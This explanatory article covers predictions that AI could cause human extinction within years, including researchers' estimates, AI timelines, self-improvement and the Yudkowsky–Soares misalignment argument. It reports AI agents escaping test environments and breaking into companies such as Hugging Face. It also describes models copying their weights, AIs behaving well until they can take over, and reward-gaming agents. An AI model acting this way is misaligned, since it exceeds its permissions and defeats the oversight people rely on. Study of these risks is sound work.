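# Could AI cause human extinction within a few years? Kill switches and the step from capability to catastrophe

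## What exactly is being predicted?

Some AI researchers believe that artificial intelligence could kill every human being, and several of them think it could happen within ten years. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies are openly trying to build it. These companies already sell agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. Much of the fear is about misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intended. A very capable agent with the wrong goal might work against people and be hard to stop. People might also deliberately use such a system against other people. Critics answer that superintelligence is not close, that somebody could switch it off, or that dangerous abilities rarely lead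 to mass death.

The argument is decades old. It reached a very large audience in the second week of September 2026, when four people who work on AI made statements that readers could easily take for a single prediction.

### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, where he had helped train new models. He had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that his main reason for leaving was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he also complained that OpenAI's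 staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios printed his reply in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

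Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen in the next few years. He said that more senior employees are more concerned.

The next day Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

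These are four different claims. Hubinger's is about everyone dying, and Marks's is about extinction or something about as bad. Christiano's numbers are for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and he treats mass death as a possible result. The death of "most people" would also leave survivors. Coxon's claim runs to about 2030, Hubinger's to 2036, Marks's to an unspecified "few years" and Christiano's to 2029. Combining them carelessly produces a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, which none of the four wrote.

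Press coverage can confuse what was predicted and who predicted it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented Christiano as backing a warning of extinction, but the quotes it used from him were about loss of control and the deaths of most people. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, although the sentence that made Coxon famous gave no percentage.

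That sentence is also a claim about what other people believe. One can check it by asking AI developers, and Hubinger's reply confirmed it for at least one of them. But the developers' sincerity doesn't show that the belief is correct.

The dates matter because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, and between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. Christiano's two figures imply a rising risk. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so reaching his 15% takes a yearly risk nearer 6% in the second and third years. This probably reads more into the numbers than he meant. He described them as a statement of subjective belief and a rough guide to the size of the problem, with no model behind them that could give precise or stable estimates.

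### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

At least three outcomes hide behind the word "doom", and they differ in who is left alive and who is in charge.

Extinction is the death of every human being. Civilizational collapse is the breakdown of the governments, trade and supply systems that keep large populations alive. It might kill billions of people, and the survivors might or might not rebuild. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people could survive, perhaps in comfort. Philosophers use a wider term, existential catastrophe, for extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment would usually count as one, but a collapse would count only if humanity never recovered.

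Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so the chance of an existential catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of extinction, and it can be much higher. Someone who gives 20% for existential catastrophe may therefore put the chance of extinction almost anywhere between 0% and 20%.

If a test showed that an AI system could help a small group start a deadly epidemic, that would be good evidence about mass death, possibly about collapse, and much weaker evidence about extinction. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people and a tenth of the world's population, and humanity recovered. The world now has more than eight billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.9% of them would still leave more than eight million. Anyone predicting extinction rather than collapse has to explain why those survivors would die out too.

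Marks supported his warning by citing AI models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Those incidents are real and bear directly on whether developers can contain their models, but they do not show that a model would try to kill anyone, or could. Similarly, proof that no AI system could kill everyone would not rule out disempowerment. Machines could take over running the world without killing anybody, for instance if people handed over one decision after another and could not take them back.

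Forecasters give different probabilities when they answer separately for each outcome. Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes a project in which AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI sets off events killing at least a tenth of the world's people before 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. In 2023, Christiano put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% on an AI takeover. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reports that he also gave 10% to 20% that spring for a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. He gave these estimates within a few weeks, and a headline writer could have presented any of them as "his" estimate.

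### The personal estimates

Researchers call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's informal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often given without a specific outcome or date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which compares several of the best-known estimates, notes that "doom" can mean extinction, collapse or loss of control. Some estimates also depend on a condition that people tend to leave out when they repeat them. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence.

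Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whom journalists often call a "godfather" of AI, has given roughly the same number for several different predictions. In April 2025, Fortune reported that he put the chance of AI taking over, which is not the same as killing everyone, at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports his estimate as 10% to 20% for extinction within three decades. Three of the five experts it consulted saw no existential risk. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a public interview in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports his estimate as 10% to 20% for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton has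 also said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10% to 20% to account for the views of people who disagree with him.

The table lists the best-known estimates and what each one refers to. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* is the source for the highest and lowest.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.999999% | Humanity wiped out | None given | TechRadar |
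| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | Constantin |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
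| Paul Christiano | 4%, then 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year, then three | Christiano |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher formerly at Meta | Under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | None given | TechRadar |

Yampolskiy has also put the chance at 99.9% over the next hundred years, while LeCun thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out than AI is. Both men know the field well, and their estimates are about as far apart as two probabilities can be, which suggests that neither used a method the other would accept. Amodei's 25% is the chance of things going really badly, which could happen in many ways that leave most people alive, so it is compatible with a very low chance of extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to use these figures to rank how worried each person is.

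On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance of extinction, Semafor reported. According to 凤凰网科技, he also said that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate, because humanity has never dealt with a technology that may soon be cleverer than people, and that it would be silly to say 1%. If nobody can estimate the number, it is hard to see what rules out 1%, but Hinton seems to be making the weaker point that great ignorance doesn't justify a reassuringly small number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly explains a p(doom) of 10% as researchers' shorthand for great uncertainty about something terrible.

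In the same interview he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. The percentage he gives has hardly changed over that time. The same chance over a shorter period is a more alarming forecast, so anyone who follows only the percentage will miss most of the change in his view.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years are irresponsible and not based on science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). In another interview that month, he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

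The bus comparison leaves much of the charge of being unscientific unanswered, since the passenger presumably has some reason to believe the 10%. It works better as an argument about what to do. When the possible loss is this large, the figure can matter even if it isn't accurate, and most people would still stay off the bus if the true risk were 2%. But the figure needs some basis, and whether it has one depends on whether the steps from today's AI to extinction are plausible.

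### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people who heard the September statements asked who stood to gain from them. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. Some called the warnings "fear marketing". The timing added to this suspicion. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a price that might value the company at close to $2 trillion.

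Coxon had written in his post that this was no marketing stunt. He soon backed this up by telling the news site Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his equity in Anthropic would have vested, or become his to keep. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is good evidence about Coxon's own motives, but not about those of Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. Still, telling the public weeks before a share sale that your employer has no plan for controlling its most important future product is an unlikely way to attract investors.

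The history also counts against the simplest version of the charge. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories agreed only that the risk deserved attention, and gave no probability or date. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints the statement and adds some signatories' personal figures, including 70% from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and more than 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four occasions since 2023 on which people more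 senior than Coxon had said much the same as he did. So the autumn share sale cannot explain the warnings, although it may explain some of the attention. A critic could still point out that AI companies were also raising money from investors in 2023.

Both sides have financial interests. Huang's company earns most of its revenue from chips for AI data centres and would lose heavily if governments slowed AI down. Neither side's interest shows that its claim is false, but these interests are a reason to give little weight to anybody's say-so and to look at the steps of the argument.

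### The five steps

The full prediction is that AI will kill every human being within about a decade, or much sooner. Disempowerment would require less, because it could happen without mass death. For extinction, all five of the following have to happen.

1. Developers build AI that is powerful enough to cause such a disaster, and they do it within the stated time.
2. The AI acts against people, or some people use it against others.
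3. Harm on a very large scale follows.
4. People fail to stop the AI or contain the harm.
5. Nobody survives.

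## Could AI systems powerful enough for this exist within a few years?

For the prediction to come true, someone must first build AI that could cause human extinction. They would have to do so by about 2030 or 2036, depending on the version of the prediction.

Such an AI would need four things that earlier chatbots lacked, though it would not have to beat people at everything. It would have to carry out a plan for weeks or months without supervision, even when people or accidents got in the way. It would need enough research skill to solve problems that nobody had solved for it. It would also need resources, such as money, computers and access to important systems, and some way of acting in the physical world, either directly or through people. It would need less of its own if people used it as a weapon, because they could supply the money and do the physical work.

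### What AI systems can do in late 2026

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the best-known assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviewed the evidence with help from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that matter for loss of control, but "not at levels that would enable" it. They defined loss of control as an AI operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI would need a combination of skills to reach that point, such as deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitors and copying itself to new computers. They reported that experts disagree about whether the result could be as bad as extinction.

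The agents they described fell well short. These agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but on longer ones they lost track of their progress or got stuck at unexpected obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Outside the laboratory, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

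This picture quickly became dated. The chart of self-copying skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. When Axios told readers in September that doomsday was not possible yet, it was relying on a seven-month-old finding.

Planning has changed most. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of task agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold a year. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The best systems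 can now work for long periods on their own. But nobody was trying to stop them, so these results don't test whether a plan against people would survive people fighting back.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent still fails on most of the projects, but it was a mistake to take the 2.5% as a sign that AI was decades away from doing such work.

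The most informative evidence about AI's research skill comes from inside the AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects much of what they have disclosed. In one comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share started below 1%.

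None of these figures measures how much of the research AI does. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues are still asking the companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI produced. In the tests they cite, models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

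A model's access to resources depends heavily on what people let it use. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate condition for loss of control, alongside the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability. In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all coincided that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People halted that incident, so it was not a loss of control in the strict sense of the February report. The panel uses a looser definition, which requires only that people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that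 AI will stay controllable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could give up control on purpose, by releasing highly independent agents.

The evidence that AI could have the necessary abilities within a few years is weakest for acting in the physical world. Anthropic mentions three working electronic devices that its models designed from scratch, and substantial progress on robotics tests. Designing a device takes much less than running a factory does. However, an AI might not need robots, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

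### How AI could speed up its own development

Some of these gaps might take many years to close at the recent pace. The shortest forecasts depend on progress speeding up through recursive self-improvement, which Coxon gave as his main reason for resigning.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, rather than the single program rewriting its own code that people often picture.

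A company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so its researchers find better training methods sooner. These methods produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the company uses that model to help develop the next one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes calling this recursive self-improvement only if each system helps build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that the next advance either takes less effort or is bigger for the same effort, and if this keeps happening from one system to the next.

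Others use the term more loosely or more strictly, which causes a lot of needless disagreement. According to a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for growth that needs no human researchers. Under the loose definition it has been happening for years, but under the strict one even AI that greatly helps researchers doesn't yet count.

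The process would shorten timelines because progress currently depends heavily on companies adding staff and computing power. The leading companies have expanded their staff two- to threefold a year, and the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a strong enough feedback loop, progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If this happened, anyone extrapolating from the old pace would expect superintelligence later than it would arrive, and people would have less time to prepare safeguards.

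### Is the loop strong enough?

The "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good thought would unquestionably follow might not happen, because discoveries tend to get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. If better AI does not make up for the growing difficulty, the cycle of AI improving AI will gradually stop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would have to be. Training methods have become about three times as efficient each year, so a model of a given ability needs a third as much computing as it did a year earlier. The people and chips devoted to research have also roughly tripled each year, so tripling efficiency seems to take three times the research effort. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of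 AI ability. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven extra points make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The actual gain seems to be about 9% per point. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and its engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would make research about 1.8 times as productive, well short of three times. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gain and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

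By these numbers, AI is already speeding up AI research, but the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. The calculation is rough. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the most recent figure was probably higher. The paper does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The acceleration might also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly first at tasks a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than at messier work. But the extinction prediction requires an AI that can get things done in a world full of people and machinery. Superhuman programming might help an AI gain that ability, but would not be enough by itself.

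### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, lists three requirements for an intelligence explosion: models must be able to keep improving models, each model must yield a bigger improvement than the one before, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction breaks all three assumptions. He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" in the next few years.

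Each step could plausibly be slowed. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI may lack the "taste" to judge which research questions are worth pursuing, in which case people would remain part of the loop. AI agents may also use up the easy improvements quickly, so that each round yields less. Testing ideas also takes chips. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Chips need data centres, and local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

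Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a few slow parts can limit the speedup of a whole process. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of research tenfold and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 for the fast part and 20 for the slow part, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the slow part would still take 20 days, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

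| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit, however fast that share goes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The slow 20% may not stay slow. If AI takes over three-quarters of it, the upper limit rises from 5 times to 20. Once everything else is fast, the remaining human work delays the whole company, which gives the company a strong reason to automate that work next. The 64% result suggests that AI may soon take over choosing what to try, which had looked like the part people would keep.

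Computing power is a tougher bottleneck, because an AI cannot quickly get more chips just by thinking. But better judgement might let it get the same results from fewer experiments. Two of the people who wrote the economics paper have tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing in this way, but their results were inconclusive. The note for METR reviews the main bottlenecks and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, so it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

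Lambert's argument seems strongest against forecasts of one or two years. It is weaker against a ten-year forecast, since steady progress from today's systems could still produce very dangerous ones by 2036.

### The latest forecasts

Most public forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people in all kinds of tasks. Forecasters' definitions of AGI vary, but all of them describe something less capable than superintelligence.

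Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can do everything the human mind can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, with superintelligence presumably later. That timeline is too slow for Coxon's date but compatible with Hubinger's.

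Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI sooner, although his definition is close to Legg's full AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years. As a demanding test, he proposed checking whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

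The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will take over AI research rather than when AGI will arrive. Its milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think this will probably happen in 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down much, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back some training this autumn. Kokotajlo, who expects the milestone soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

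They changed their minds because of an estimate from METR, which put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The same method then puts AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times, which is a wide range for a number that changed a forecast so much. Fast progress today also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because that depends on how much each further improvement adds.

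*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the group famous, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. The scenario was too fast on most things they could measure, though the speed-up from AI now appears to be five months ahead of it.

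Their forecast dates also change. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He and his colleagues had based such forecasts on the length of coding task that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder.

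Recent history doesn't support discounting these predictions heavily as hype. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years is off by the same factor, AGI could take up to nine years. That would still fall within Hubinger's decade, but it would leave little time for everything that has to happen after AGI.

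### Is superintelligence a fairy tale?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks these forecasts are about something nobody knows how to make. The day after the first September statements, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence may not be possible. If it is, he thinks it will require many key innovations beyond large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and that making those models bigger will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a "trope" that futurists have peddled since the 1960s and that lets them avoid technical details.

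He is right that nobody has a recipe. His complaint about details is weaker, since economists have worked out what self-improvement would require and compared it with data from the companies. The companies are also not simply scaling up, since Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The agents that went from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index are built on language models, and so are those that now contribute to AI research. This doesn't prove that they will become superintelligent. But if key innovations are missing, AI can increasingly help to look for them, and Newport's post gives no technical reason why it would fail to find them.

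Newport also argues that dangerous agents are a design choice. Millions of software developers use language-model agents every day with few problems. In his account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because OpenAI had added risky features, removed restrictions and run them in a poorly secured environment to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest. He expects more such "cyber mayhem" from these companies but no catastrophe, and thinks they could avoid the mayhem by building useful products and taking sensible precautions.

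The UN Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. Its members worry more that agents may pick up unintended goals from the way companies now train them, then deliberately disregard safety instructions and hide what they are doing. In that case, a developer could leave out every risky feature and still end up with a dangerous agent.

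Companies have strong reasons to build dangerous abilities into AI, even where they could choose not to. Working for a long time without supervision is among the abilities a rogue AI would need most, and customers also pay for it. Models from several developers have broken out of their test environments, so the problem is not confined to the two companies that Newport considers too "weird" to act reasonably. He may be right that language models will not become dangerous by themselves, but many people are working to give them abilities that could make them dangerous.

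## Why would an AI system act against people?

An AI system could act against people because it is misaligned or because somebody uses it as a weapon. The argument that AI could cause extinction has problems at a different step in each case.

Some people already want to kill others and could use AI to do it, so misuse is a danger even if the AI has no harmful goals of its own. Misuse would also require a less capable AI than a takeover would, so this danger could come sooner. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange from 2019 in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, said that misuse worried him even without superintelligence. LeCun thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, but he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people will almost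 certainly turn AI into a weapon.

Misuse of AI is more likely to lead to mass death, or to a few people holding power over everyone else, than to extinction. Hardly anybody wants every human dead, including themselves and their families. Terrorists usually want survivors to give in to them, and a dictator needs people to rule. Misuse could still end in extinction if a rare attacker wanted that, or if a weapon spread much further than its users intended.

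A catastrophe caused by misalignment is harder to start. Anyone predicting one has to explain why a product that companies train to be helpful would turn against its users, and the AI would have to do most of the work itself. But the later steps would be easier for a misaligned superintelligence, because it would not need food or breathable air, might have no reason to spare anyone, and would treat attempts to stop it as obstacles. That is probably why most predictions of extinction, as opposed to mass death, depend on misalignment.

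### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known argument that AI would act against people is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They are warning about future systems rather than existing ones, and they give no date.

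Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers, then run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model performs well. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, explains that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". The procedure rewards good behaviour but does not write a goal into the model, and more than one goal could lead to the same behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having their values.

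Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training an AI to succeed trains it to want things. They mean "want" only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win, which is that it looks for another way to win whatever its opponent does. An AI that can finish a project lasting months has to get around obstacles in much the same way. Developers can't easily leave out this persistence, because the AI needs it to finish the project.

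They expect the AI's goals to differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but it also gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to good food only until they invented junk food. An AI might likewise pick up goals that match helpfulness during training but diverge from it when the AI gains new powers. Researchers have seen small cases of this. Thorstad (2026), a philosopher who doubts the larger argument, describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

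Finally, people would be in the way. A superintelligence could use more energy and materials for almost any large goal, including the air, water and sunlight that people depend on. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them. Or it might kill people without intending to, if its machinery multiplied until the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI compares this to how builders treat crabgrass on a construction site.

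Engineers normally make a product safe by testing it and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail because every test takes place before the AI can overpower humanity, and the first serious mistake after that could not be corrected. Kraus doubts that the change will be so abrupt. If abilities grow gradually, developers will meet AI that can do real damage but cannot take over, and they can learn from it, as they had the chance to do after the break-ins of 2026. MIRI replies that an AI that had the wrong goals and understood its situation would behave well until it could take over, so good test results would be least reliable when developers most needed them. Gradual progress therefore helps only while developers can detect the aims an AI is trying to hide.

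### Why different goals could call for the same actions

Yudkowsky and Soares do not know what a superintelligence would want, and their argument does not require them to. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things, such as resources and its own survival. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called tendencies to seek such things "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. In the standard definition, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

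Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI could care only about calculating the digits of pi, which would give it a reason to turn more and more matter into computers. Even an AI with a modest goal, such as making just 32 paperclips, could always use more resources to check again that there really were 32. But Bostrom also noted that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks an easy way to do so, or if it faces rivals as strong as itself.

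Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they prove that in many situations the best plan for most goals is one that keeps options open. As a simplified example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. One action leads straight to one of them, while another lets the agent choose later among the other nine. The second action is better for the agent nine times out of ten, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. But the proof assumes an ideal agent that always finds the best plan, and its result holds for most possible goals, which may not include the ones training would produce.

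### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun and Zador think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They argue that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate, and that AI never needed a survival instinct because it did not evolve.

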